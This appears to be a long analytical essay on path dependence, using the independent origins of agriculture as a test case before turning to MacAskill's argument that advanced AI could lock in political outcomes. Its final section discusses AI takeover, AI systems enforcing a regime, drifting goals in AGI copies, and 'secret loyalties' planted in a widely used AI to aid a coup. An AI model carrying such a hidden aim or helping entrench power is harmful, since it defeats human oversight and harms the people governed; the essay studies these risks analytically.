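| φ | Left after 10 years | Left after 50 years | Left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
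| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% | Almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If φ is 0, history does not matter. If it is between 0 and 1, the past affects the present, but its influence fades and the series always moves back toward the same average, a/(1 − φ). The report of the Society for Political Methodology's 2010 *Conference on Path Dependence* classes such processes as outcome-dependent but not equilibrium-dependent. Early shocks keep their full effect only when φ reaches 1.

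Even then, the series may not settle. If φ is 1 and the shocks stay the same size, it wanders indefinitely. The share of maroon balls in a Polya urn also has a φ of 1, because the expected share after the next draw equals the current share. But its shocks shrink as the urn fills, so it settles. This is why, according to the conference report, path dependence depends on the size of the shocks as well as on φ, and on whether φ changes over time.

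A researcher could estimate φ to see whether it equals 1, but a short series rarely gives a clear answer. Suppose φ is 1 and there are 50 years of data. According to standard statistical tables, nine estimates in ten will fall between about 0.73 and 1. An estimate of 0.85 is therefore compatible with shocks that last forever, but also with a true value of 0.9, at which half of any shock has gone within seven years. The researcher could not tell from these data whether shocks permanently change the long-run course or fade away.

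A change in the rules makes this worse. If a new constitution permanently raises a party's average vote, the series will move to a new level and stay there, much as it would if φ were 1. A statistical test might then wrongly indicate that every small shock had a lasting effect, when only the constitution did. Knowing that the constitution changed that year would help more than another decade of figures.

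More series can help if they are independent. Fifty regions that copy each other's policies provide much less information than fifty separate histories, for the same reason that Kelly's neighbouring villages do. Societies that developed without contact are therefore especially valuable, even though there are few of them and their records are poor.

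## Agriculture as a test case

Several peoples developed farming independently, whereas every country that industrialized after Britain learned from it. Agriculture is therefore the closest thing in history to a repeated experiment with a transformative technology, and its consequences have had thousands of years to appear.

The word "farming" covers cultivation, domestication and agriculture, which can begin thousands of years apart. Schultz, Gawne and Peregrine (2021) distinguish the three in *The Convergent Evolution of Agriculture in Humans and Insects*. Cultivation means helping a plant to grow, for instance by clearing ground and sowing seed. Domestication is genetic change that makes a plant or animal more useful to people and less fit for life in the wild. Agriculture in the strict sense begins only when people depend on what they grow. A village that sows some wild barley but lives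 mostly on gazelle has cultivation, but not domestication or agriculture.

### How often farming began

Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, counted at least 11 regions where people independently domesticated plants or animals. Most of these origins date to about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago or about 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. The count has risen as archaeologists have worked in more places. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, put it at about ten. Twenty years later, Dorian Fuller and Tim Denham, in the volume edited by Schultz and colleagues, put it at 14 or more and perhaps as many as 23.

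The main evidence that the best-studied origins of farming were separate is that each region started with its own plants and none seems to have had farming neighbours at the time. In eastern North America, for example, people began to grow sunflowers, goosefoot, marsh elder and a local squash around 6,000 years ago. Maize from Mexico reached them only about 4,000 years later and remained a minor crop for most of the next thousand years. The order of domestication also differed between regions, with crops coming thousands of years before animals in the Americas but after them in Africa, Arabia and India.

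The exact number of origins matters less than it seems, because the boundaries between them are blurred. *Barley domestication* (Allaby, 2015) discusses evidence that barley came from wild populations spread across the Levant and beyond, so even the Near Eastern "centre" may have been several. Larson and colleagues also warn that archaeologists cannot always tell an independent origin from one inspired by a neighbour. Someone who had heard that people elsewhere planted seeds could have tried it with a local grass, and the remains would look much like those of an independent origin.

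### Impossible, then compulsory

Our species is about 200,000 years old and lived by hunting and gathering for more than 95 per cent of that time. Then people in at least 11 regions began to domesticate plants or animals within about 8,000 years. Richerson and colleagues explain the timing by climate. They argue that farming was impossible during the last ice age and, in the long run, compulsory after it:

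1. The weather of the last ice age was too erratic. Sediments off California record swings in water temperature of about 8°C, compared with about 2°C since. Much of the world was also drier, and the air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, against 250 when the ice age ended, so plants grew less.
2. Farmers could not have lived with such weather. Even now it destroys perhaps 10 per cent of a typical country's crops. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade, and stored grain can carry a village through a winter but not through several failed harvests.
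3. People need thousands of years to develop a way of life based on plants. Even in the Near East, a fast case, the change from ordinary foraging to farming villages took about 4,000 years. During the ice age the climate would have shifted before anyone got that far.
4. About 11,600 years ago the climate became warmer, wetter and much steadier, which removed the obstacle in many places at once.
5. From then on, groups that got more food from their land outgrew their neighbours and took over their territory, or the neighbours copied them. This "competitive ratchet" is a form of competitive selection.

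Other archaeologists had proposed that the human population grew slowly until hunger forced people to farm. To test this, Richerson and colleagues used the logistic equation, a standard model of population growth:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Under logistic growth, a population that grows at 1 per cent a year when food is plentiful, and starts at 1 per cent of the number the land can support, reaches 99 per cent of that number in about 920 years. At the same rate, ten thousand people would fill the whole Old World, at one person per square kilometre, in about 1,400 years. Modern humans had lived through some 30,000 years of the ice age, so they must have felt population pressure many times without taking up farming.

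Hardship also explains the timing of agriculture poorly. The Natufians of the Levant had settled in villages and were harvesting wild cereals when a severe cold spell began about 12,900 years ago. Many of them went back to a mobile life, although some archaeologists think the cold drove the Natufians to plant crops. About fifteen similar climate swings earlier in the ice age had produced no farmers anywhere. Cosmos' *Agriculture arose from surplus, not hunger* reports later modelling in which conditions were improving at every known centre of domestication when it began there. The modelling could not show whether the first farmers belonged to comfortable villages or to groups on the margins.

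*The Ant and the Grasshopper* offers a rival climate theory based on seasonality. If summers and winters become more different, people have reason to store food and to stay near their stores. Once settled, they are well placed to farm. This would explain why many early farmers ate less well than foragers, since they would have accepted less food on average in return for a steadier supply. In either theory, the start of farming depended on a change in the climate.

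The climate was also warm around 125,000 years ago. Carbon dioxide stayed high for about 20,000 years, and some records suggest 10,000 years of stable climate, but nobody seems to have farmed. Richerson and colleagues answer that people then did not yet behave like modern humans, and that other records show a less stable climate. Both answers are plausible, but they leave the theory with only one period known to have had both capable people and a suitable climate.

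The ratchet has critics. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, find little support for the idea that foragers switched because farming gave them more food for their work. The ratchet could still operate, because it depends on food per acre rather than per hour. If a valley feeds 50 foragers or 500 farmers, the farmers will probably win a fight over it even if each works harder and eats worse. *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* goes further, arguing that farming yielded no more food than foraging for a given time and territory. In this view, farming spread where it best reconciled people's wish to control their own food with their need to cooperate in larger groups. If so, foragers who had another way of cooperating were under much less pressure to change.

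Events after farming was established fit the ratchet better. Farming reached the Atlantic coast of Europe about 6,000 years ago, some 4,000 years after it began in the Near East. Ancient DNA has shown that people descended from farmers in Anatolia carried it across most of the continent. But in Denmark and Spain, the frontier between farmers and foragers stayed in place for long periods.

### Eleven cases or one?

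The same change of climate preceded all 11 origins of agriculture, so they are not independent trials and cannot show what people would have done without it. They also all involved a single species. If farming depends on something peculiar to humans, such as the ability to teach children a complicated routine, that trait was present in every case, and comparing the cases cannot show how much it mattered.

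Insects give a partial check on how contingent farming is. Ants, termites and beetles separately evolved the ability to grow fungi for food, and Schultz and colleagues count at least 15 origins among insects. They suggest that human and insect farmers needed similar preconditions, including a central place to store food, a highly social way of life and a fairly stable climate. Farming is still rare, though, with only a few dozen known origins in the history of animal life.

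It is also hard to know how many regions had the chance to invent farming but did not. Foragers in California and Australia had not taken it up when Europeans arrived, and most of Europe received farming from elsewhere. In each case, outside contact ended the period in which foragers could have invented farming independently, so nobody can know whether they would have done so in another five thousand years.

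Suppose, for illustration, that 13 isolated regions each had a 5 per cent chance of starting to farm in any thousand years. Over 11,000 years, each region would have a 43 per cent chance of starting (1 − 0.95¹¹), but the chance that at least one of the 13 would start is more than 99.9 per cent. Farming could therefore have been almost certain to start somewhere, even if it was less likely than not to start in any given region, and competition would then have spread it to most of the others. The real chance per region was probably higher than 5 per cent, since so many regions did start.

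Farming began many thousands of years later in some regions than in others, which also helps to show that the origins were separate. If a stable climate had been a sufficient cause, all the regions should have started at about the same time, so local plants, customs and luck must have had a good deal of influence over when farming began. Given the climate and the species, the origins are reasonably independent evidence, but they can't show what would have happened in a different climate or with a different species in place of humans.

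### Slow domestication, and ways back

Wild wheat and barley drop their seeds when ripe. Domesticated varieties keep them until somebody threshes the ear, so they cannot easily spread without people. Some researchers had estimated that early farmers could have made this change within 100 or 200 years. According to Larson and colleagues, the archaeological record for wheat, barley and rice suggests the change took 2,000 to 4,000 years.

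The slower pace implies that farmers would barely have noticed the change. In a simple model where plants breed true, a variety whose share grows from 1 to 99 per cent in 200 generations needs an advantage of about 4.6 per cent in each generation. If it takes 3,000 generations, the advantage is about 0.3 per cent, too small for anyone harvesting a field to see. People who cut stalks with sickles would have lost the loose seeds and carried home those still attached to the stalk. Sowing part of that harvest would have changed the crop without their intending it.

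Not every crop changed this way. People pick squashes one at a time and can taste which are bitter, and at least one American species had lost its bitterness within 800 years of the first evidence for its domestication. Some Asian cooks deliberately favoured sticky rice. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, report that scholars have moved over the past decade towards models of slow, unconscious domestication but still disagree about whether people played a conscious part.

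Many societies also stopped partway for thousands of years. The Jomon people of Japan lived in settled villages by 11,000 years ago, made huge quantities of pottery and ate large amounts of acorns and other plants. The first clear domesticates appear there only about 3,000 years ago, and intensive rice farming came from the mainland about 500 years after that. In Mexico, people grew squash for some 4,000 years before they began the shift to full farming with maize and beans. Native Californians lived in settled communities that relied on acorns and never took up maize, although their neighbours in drier country grew it with irrigation.

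Some societies gave up farming. It spread into part of the Great Basin, in the western United States, around a thousand years ago, but people there later returned to foraging. Something similar happened in southern Sweden. Polynesian farmers who reached Hawaii and New Zealand lived largely by foraging for a few centuries, until their numbers grew. Richerson and colleagues call such reversals rare, and none of them lasted on a continental scale. In terms of the two-condition model, a farming society could return to foraging, but it was much less likely to do so than a foraging society was to take up farming.

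Bowles and Choi (2013), in *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene*, explain why farming was so hard to start. Mobile foragers almost certainly shared most of their food. In a band of 20 that divides everything equally, a woman who clears a plot and grows 100 kilograms of grain gets only five kilograms for herself. She has little reason to do the work unless others accept that the crop is hers. But ownership made little sense for foragers, because a herd of gazelle is hard to fence off. The property rights that farming needed therefore depended on something like farming already existing.

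Their model resolves the puzzle by including groups that compete and sometimes copy each other. Crops, houses and penned animals are easy to identify as someone's and to defend, so a group that happened to begin farming could also begin to respect possession. Each practice then helped sustain the other, and groups with both tended to spread. The Santa Fe Institute (2013), where Bowles works, summarizes the result as farming and property depending on each other. This mutual dependence resembles Page's urn in which red and maroon balls support each other, and it helps explain why both the old arrangement and the new one could persist.

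In their later article, Bowles and Choi propose that the first farmers came from rare groups of settled foragers who already recognised possession. If so, the transition was unlikely in an average band but much less unlikely somewhere in the world, because there were a great many bands and several thousand years in which it could happen. The proposal's weak point is the evidence for property, since archaeologists can find a private storeroom but not the rules about who was allowed to open it.

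### Did farming lead to states?

About 15,000 years ago, nearly all humans lived in small mobile bands, most of them fairly egalitarian. By 5,000 years ago, there were states in Mesopotamia and Egypt whose elites controlled the land and passed on their privileges, as *The economics of early inequality* recounts. States later arose in the Americas too. The most important question for judging how much people can influence a technology's course is whether farming made this outcome likely or whether farmers could have settled into quite different societies.

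The broadest evidence for convergence comes from Seshat, a databank in which historians and archaeologists code the features of past societies. In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues used it to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They grouped 51 variables into nine characteristics, such as population, levels of hierarchy, money and writing. The single score that best summarised the differences between societies, called the first principal component, accounted for about three quarters of the variation. This is the result one would get if each pair of characteristics had a correlation of about 0.7. One could therefore make a good guess from a society's population about whether it had officials and written records.

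Later work with the same databank found more structure. Miranda and Freeman (2020) analysed 271 societies in *The two types of society* and found two clearly separate broad types, with five smaller groups inside them. Societies that pass quickly from one condition to another would also leave few examples in between, so the two types need not be two end states. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* describes societies that first grew in size, then improved their records and economies, and then grew again. The societies differed most in the middle of this sequence and became more alike afterwards.

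These results are weaker evidence of inevitability than the three-quarters figure suggests. The 414 societies include long series from the same places, and many of them borrowed writing or money from neighbours, so there are far fewer than 414 independent cases. Three of the nine characteristics measure size directly, and large societies tend to have more of most things. Gaps in the record can also mislead. Researchers who had used Seshat to study the origin of moralising gods withdrew their 2019 article after critics showed that they had treated missing information as evidence of absence. Most important, the nine characteristics do not include how free people were or how men treated women, so life can be very different in two societies with the same score.

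In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argued against the idea of a standard sequence. They pointed to foragers on the north-west coast of North America who kept slaves, and to large early settlements with no sign of a king. Their best-known example is the Trypillia culture of Ukraine, where thousands of people lived together about 6,000 years ago in large rings of similar houses, without palaces or central stores. The Trypillia people were farmers who manured their cereals and pulses with dung from their cattle (Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues, *Unravelling domestication*, 2025). Graeber and Wengrow concluded that people had chosen their political arrangements far more freely than the standard sequence allows.

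Critics of *The Dawn of Everything* replied that the lack of a palace at the great Trypillia settlements does not prove that nobody ruled them. The historian Walter Scheidel also objected that the book does not explain why states eventually came to govern most of humanity. That objection is fair, but it concerns whether large stateless societies could last, not whether they could exist. People left the Trypillia settlements after some centuries. The settlements are good evidence that many farmers could live together without an obvious state, but not that they could have done so indefinitely beside one.

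The political scientist James Scott attributed the rise of the first states largely to the crops people grew. In *Against the Grain* (2017) he observed that these states appeared some four thousand years after people had begun to farm and settle, so farming alone cannot have been enough to produce them. Nearly all of them lived on grain. Cereals are easy to tax because they ripen above ground at a predictable time and officials can see, measure, store and carry them, whereas a farmer can leave cassava in the soil until the tax collector has gone. Scott added that early states were fragile and that their subjects often ran away. However, he drew mainly on Mesopotamia, and the causation may run the other way, with rulers making their subjects grow grain because it was easy to tax.

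Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, tested whether growing cereals led to hierarchy. Hierarchy could also lead to cereals, since a ruler can order people to plant wheat. They therefore compared how much food the land in each place could yield from cereals with how much it could yield from roots and tubers. Rulers cannot change the climate, so this difference should affect hierarchy only through what people grow. They found that cereals increased hierarchy, while the productivity of the land had no similar effect. Societies that lived on roots and tubers had about as much hierarchy as societies that did not farm. In a summary from the University of Warwick (2022), Mayshar calls productive root crops "a curse of plenty", because they prevented states from emerging and so held back economic development.

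The design is stronger than a list of examples, but it assumes that land suited to cereals did not encourage states in other ways, for instance by being easier to march across. There are also exceptions. Hawaiian chiefs ruled large populations that lived mainly on taro and sweet potatoes, and people in the Andes learned to freeze-dry potatoes, which made them as easy to store as grain. Conversely, the Trypillia settlements grew cereals but show no clear sign of taxation.

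Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested the economist Ester Boserup's idea that differences in gender roles began with differences in farming. Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, so where people used ploughs, men did most of the fieldwork and women worked nearer home. Where people used hoes, women did more of the farming. They found that descendants of plough-using societies have less equal views about women today, and fewer women in paid work, politics and business. The pattern appeared between countries, between districts of the same country, and between ethnic groups in the same district. To help separate the plough's effect from other causes, they also used the suitability of the land for crops that benefit from ploughing, much as Mayshar and colleagues did with cereals.

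Their most telling test compares children of immigrants who were born and raised in the same country. Those whose ancestors used the plough still held less equal views of men and women. Present laws and wages cannot explain the difference, because everyone in the comparison lived under the same ones. But ploughs spread across a continuous block of Europe, Asia and North Africa that also shared religions, empires and ways of inheriting land. Kelly found that this kind of geographical clustering could inflate results. The test does not by itself separate the plough's influence from the rest of that history, because the children of immigrants inherit both.

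Both of these studies are about divergence, but neither shows much contingency. If soil and climate determine who grows what, and if cereals lead to states and heavy ploughs lead to unequal families, then each region may have had only one likely outcome, and the outcomes differ because the regions do. Graeber and Wengrow make the stronger claim that people in the same surroundings could have chosen otherwise. The best evidence for this would be neighbours with similar land but different politics. Graeber and Wengrow offered one such pair, the slave-owning foragers of the north-west coast and the Californians to the south, who mostly kept no slaves. But the two peoples lived on different staple foods, so even this comparison is not clean.

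### What an early farmer could have changed

How contingent agriculture looks depends on the outcome in question. The judgements below take the climate of the past 11,600 years as given.

| Outcome | Contingency | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People farm somewhere | Low | At least 11 origins within about 8,000 years |
| A given region invents farming for itself | Moderate | California and Australia had not done so after more than 11,000 years |
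| The crops people grow | Moderate | Local plants limited the choice, and new crops sometimes displaced old ones |
| Some farmers come to live under states | Low | States arose separately in the Old World and the Americas |
| A given farming people forms a state | Moderate | Cereals made it more likely, with exceptions both ways |
| How free and equal people are | Possibly high | Farming societies varied widely, but nobody has measured this well |

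The fourth judgement is less secure than the first because it rests on fewer independent cases and on two large regions. The last judgement is the least secure, and it matters most to the question of whether the arrival of farming could have gone better.

Garfinkel's person in 10,000 BC would have had almost no influence on the first outcome. If she had persuaded her band never to plant anything, another band would have done so, in her valley or on another continent. She could not have foreseen the states either, since they were thousands of years away and depended on crops that did not yet exist in their later form. Even the grain changed too slowly for her to notice in her lifetime.

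People who lived much later could better foresee the effects of their choices. Once a village had a common granary, anyone could see that whoever controlled it would have power over the rest. Villagers could argue about who should hold the key, presumably with different outcomes in different places. But their decisions might not last, because a village that kept its granary in common could still lose its land to a kingdom that taxed its subjects and fed an army. Customs that did little to strengthen or weaken a society had a better chance of surviving. The division of work between men and women may have been one of these, and if the plough results hold up, it outlasted every government under which it began. But the farmers who first sent men out with the plough and kept women nearer home were trying to prepare a field for sowing, and they could not have known that their descendants might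 still divide work this way thousands of years later.

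## Whether advanced AI could make an outcome permanent

William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI may soon give people the means to make some outcomes last about as long as civilisation does. The people who first farmed with ploughs had no means of imposing their wishes on later generations, and nearly everything that past rulers and founders tried to make permanent has since changed or disappeared. Many people infer that the effects of present choices "wash out", because so many later events intervene that the choices no longer make any predictable difference. MacAskill's paper is a response to this objection.

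### The washing-out objection

People who expect decisions about AI to last sometimes cite the design of the American Constitution or the outcome of the Second World War. Garfinkel replied in 2018 that few decisions have had effects lasting hundreds of years, and that people could rarely have predicted which option would turn out better. The most prominent exceptions he found were choices about the major religions, which have lasted thousands of years. He also thought it hard to judge what anyone should want to preserve while the rest of the world changes dramatically.

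The US Constitution shows how making an institution permanent could also preserve its injustices. John Adams, later the second American president, wrote in 1787 that the institutions Americans were making would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years". Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls the remark prophetic. But the Constitution drafted that year also required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. If the founders had been able to make the whole document permanent, that requirement would still be in force.

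Many people who accept the objection make an exception for human extinction, which nobody could reverse. MacAskill thinks this exception is weaker than it seems. He estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived, and a roughly 50 per cent chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. If both chances were exactly 50 per cent and independent, the region would have a one in four chance of staying empty after such an extinction. Someone who expects the replacements to be as good as humans should therefore value preventing that extinction about a quarter as much as they would if nothing could replace humans.

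After a takeover, AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run therefore has to judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to make that judgement while refusing to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. His percentages are guesses, but this argument does not depend on them.

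### What long-term lock-in means

MacAskill prefers the definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can. On their definition, a feature of the world locks in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities having more than a trivial probability.

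Suppose five forms of government each have a 20 per cent chance of prevailing in the long run. A war then raises one form's chance to 96 per cent and lowers the others' to 1 per cent each. The war is a long-term lock-in event, even if the favoured government takes another century to form.

*What is lock in* cites a different definition from Stafforini and Vandermerwe (2023), under which a property of the world locks in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The two definitions differ over events like the early loss of a queen in chess, which makes the result fairly clear even though the position on the board will change with every move. Finnveden and his co-authors would count such an event because it settles the result. MacAskill also wants to include rulers who could change society at any time but never choose to, whom a definition based on the impossibility of escape would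 exclude.

Since "notable" and "much less" are matters of degree, no sharp line separates long-term lock-in from other lasting effects. MacAskill therefore builds his argument on effects that meet three conditions:

1. They could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently.
2. They can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.
3. They change how good one should expect the future to be, even in the very long run.

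The first two conditions correspond to contingency and persistence. The third is close to Garfinkel's requirement that people can tell good effects from bad ones in advance.

### More control over the future

MacAskill accepts that societies have always been in flux but denies that they must remain so. He compares them to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but it doesn't explain why society would settle. He argues that it might because technology could give people more control over what happens after they are gone and could remove many of the disturbances that have upset earlier plans.

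Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died childless in 1558, and within a year her half-sister Elizabeth had outlawed the Mass. Mary could not outlive her opponents, choose her successor's beliefs or leave behind an institution that would reliably carry out her wishes. MacAskill describes technologies that could remove each of these limits.

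The first is an institution that AI enforces. He imagines a dominant power, which might be a country, an alliance or a company, that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It would proceed as follows:

1. Train an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AGI control of the government, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes.
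3. Store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places so that no single disaster destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check whether later versions, which have gone on learning, still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step, which has no precedent, to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of having judges interpret their text. A country that did not dominate the world could set up the same arrangement within its borders, and it would last if the country kept a stable share of power. Two countries could also build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, provided each could verify that the other's robots were loyal to the treaty.

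Such verification may be hard. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest whose entrants wrote software to check that objects presented for dismantling were real nuclear weapons. The software had to appear sound to experts who read the code while secretly approving fakes. The winning program changed the amount of data being analyzed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass. A neural network is much harder to read than an ordinary program, and Assadi doubts that future AI systems will necessarily understand their own workings much better than people understand their brains. MacAskill's treaty depends on large advances in interpreting AI systems.

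Very long lives would remove the limit that death puts on how long someone can hold power. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind to a computer or trained an AGI to imitate him closely. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a less extreme effect. The people in power when it arrived could stay there for as long as they avoided accidents and enemies.

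Even rulers who die could design their successors. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually choose their children's. A dictator who chose his subjects' preferences would need no secret police, because they would sincerely support him. Societies without a dictator could also lose a source of change. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If morality improves in the same way, a generation that designs its children to share its opinions may also pass on its mistakes.

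Finally, people might be able to edit their own minds. A believer could make his faith immune to evidence, or a party member could make her loyalty permanent to prove her commitment. Some changes would leave a person with no motive to reverse them. For example, someone could make himself want to obey a teacher and also want to keep that desire. MacAskill worries that communities would press their members to adopt such fixed attitudes, including members who will hold power for a very long time.

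### Fewer disturbances

Even a ruler who never dies can lose power to an invention, a famine, a revolt or a foreign army. MacAskill expects technological disturbances to decline as a civilisation approaches technological maturity, the point at which it has made essentially every discovery it could. At that point, no new weapon or medium of communication would upset the balance of power. Even before then, advanced AI could help governments forecast floods and epidemics and avoid the mistakes that led past rulers to lose power.

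Competition between countries would also decline if one person, group or country came to dominate the world. MacAskill says a world dictatorship would not fix every outcome permanently, because the dictator might reflect on his values or give up power. But he would face no pressure to justify his views, and he might never hear an opposing argument. MacAskill adds that people who win contests for such power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

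One route to such a dictatorship would be a coup carried out with AI. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several means, including better surveillance and "secret loyalties", in which somebody gives a widely used AI system a hidden aim of helping one person or group. The source describes this as a newly formulated threat with little empirical work behind it.

A balance among several powers could also last if defence became much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks the distances between stars might give defenders a permanent advantage. The groups that first settled each star system could then keep it, trade it or leave it to their heirs, and the original division would affect the distribution of power from then on. That division would favour whoever was strongest when settlement began if systems went to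 the first to arrive, or whoever was richest if they were auctioned.

He thinks settlement could start surprisingly soon after AI begins to accelerate technology. He estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. However, this energy estimate does not show that anyone could build a probe that survives the journey, or that a settler could easily defend a distant star.

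### A judgement about this century

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely possible values spread around their average. He attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or AI takeover.

An example with invented numbers illustrates a fall of a third in the variance. Suppose that events this century will lead to one of two equally likely world orders. Futures have an average value of 40 under the first and 60 under the second, with a variance of 200 within each group. The difference between the averages adds 100, making the total variance 300. Once people know which world order they have, the variance falls to 200. The standard deviation, which measures spread in the original units, falls only from about 17 to about 14.

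On MacAskill's estimate, most of the uncertainty would remain at the end of the century. An expected fall of a third is also consistent with very different beliefs about how it happens. One person might expect the century to resolve about a third of the uncertainty however events unfold, while another sees a one-in-three chance that it resolves everything and a two-in-three chance that it resolves nothing. The figure is MacAskill's judgement, and he gives no measurement or model to derive it from.

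He gives more specific reasons for thinking such events likely. When he wrote, forecasts on Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He thinks advanced AI would more likely than not lead to explosive technological and industrial growth, in which even a small lead could soon become decisive. Leaders would then have good reasons to strengthen surveillance, for example to stop terrorists from making biological weapons, and the same surveillance would protect the leaders themselves. Leaders who expected to live indefinitely would also gain more from staying in power.

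Finally, rulers have often tried to eliminate rival beliefs. MacAskill cites the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350. The case is good evidence that rulers will try to entrench their values and can permanently destroy an alternative. It is weaker evidence that they can preserve the values they impose, since the Catholic Church lost much of northern Europe to Protestantism two centuries later.

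### Lock-in escape velocity

A government might gain permanent control in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make another 20 very probable, and those 20 to prepare for 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with a rocket fast enough never to fall back. If he is right, the outcome could be decided well before anyone has built an institution that could last for ever.

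Whether such a regime can last indefinitely depends on how quickly its chance of falling declines. The table compares three regimes, each with a 10 per cent chance of falling in the first period. For the second regime, the chance in each period is 10 per cent divided by the period's number. For the third, the chance halves each period.

| Chance of falling in successive periods | Survive 20 periods | Survive 1,000 periods | Survive a million periods |
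|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% and so on | 12% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 69% | 47% | 24% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 81% | 81% | 81% |

About 81 per cent of regimes of the third kind never fall, because their chances of falling in each period never add up to more than 20 per cent. Regimes of the second kind become safer in every period, but they all fall eventually because the sum of their chances grows without limit. A regime can last for ever only if its risks shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

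Longer terms in power are therefore not enough to make a regime permanent. If MacAskill's leaders double their term each time but still have a 10 per cent chance of falling in every term, they are in the first row and eventually lose power. They could still last so long that, for anyone alive today, their rule may be hard to distinguish from permanence. If the first term is ten years, twenty terms add up to about 10.5 million years, and 12 per cent of such regimes would survive all twenty.

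The risks must also be ones that power can reduce. A government can learn to detect conspiracies, and each success may make the next one easier. But it may not be able to reduce the chance that its own leaders quarrel or that an AI system has an unnoticed flaw. Suppose such dangers keep the chance of falling at or above 0.1 per cent a period. If regimes start with a 10 per cent risk and halve it each period until they reach that floor, about 30 per cent would survive 1,000 periods and practically none would survive a million. By the reasoning of the ergodic theorem, any route out, however unlikely, can eventually make a society's starting point irrelevant, provided that there is also a route back.

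MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may already have achieved something like escape velocity. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries and have gained power. If the United States won a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and AI systems then enforced those values, the founders would have steered the long-term future in a direction they preferred. But Garfinkel could reasonably count this success as luck, because it would depend on an American victory that no one in 1787 could have predicted and on later generations having removed parts of the founders' design.

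### Drift, copies and second thoughts

A computer can copy a file exactly and detect damage to it. If a government stored an AGI at ten sites, each with a 1 per cent chance of destruction in a century, the chance of independent accidents destroying all ten in the same century would be about one in a hundred billion billion. The greater danger is a single event that affects every copy, such as a war or a faulty update. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need to keep its chance of fatal failure below about one in 14,000 per century.

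An exact copy of an AI system also might not behave the same way. A constitution written today would have to cover inventions and kinds of mind that its authors never imagined. If the original AGI learned nothing, it might misjudge these cases, but if it learned about them, it could change. Assadi notes that operators could reset a system whose goals had drifted, but somebody would first have to recognise the drift and still have the authority to act. If the builders misunderstood the system's goal from the start, their precautions would preserve the mistake.

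The thousands of copies in MacAskill's regime of Stalins might conspire against each other as readily as Stalin's colleagues feared he would conspire against them. Stalin wanted supreme power for himself, and a copy that shared this desire would want it for itself. A ruler would do better to fill the government with minds that wanted to obey him, so designed successors look like a more reliable way to make a regime permanent than copies of the ruler.

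Rulers may also change their minds. People who live for thousands of years would have far more time to learn from experience, and the ability to edit one's own mind could speed up change as easily as prevent it. MacAskill partly anticipates this, because his concern about lasting values extends to those that include a method for their own revision. If a ruler revised her values by a method she had chosen at the start, that choice would still matter. But the harder it is to foresee where such revisions will lead, the less reason there is to prefer one ruler to another now, and the harder it is to meet the third condition.

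MacAskill's mechanisms directly answer the claim that nothing lasts, but they do little to show that people can recognise in advance what ought to last, and Garfinkel's doubts remain strongest on this second point. MacAskill can point to easy cases, since hardly anyone would want a sadist to rule the world for ever. Choosing between two well-meant constitutions, or two ways of dividing up the stars, would be much harder. MacAskill's estimate also shows how far he disagrees with Garfinkel, who doubted that irreversible decisions about AI would come soon, even if progress was rapid.

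### Competition that nobody controls

The mechanisms described so far assume that somebody wins control and uses it. Assadi examines the possibility that nobody does. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming, because foragers never collectively decided to give up their way of life.

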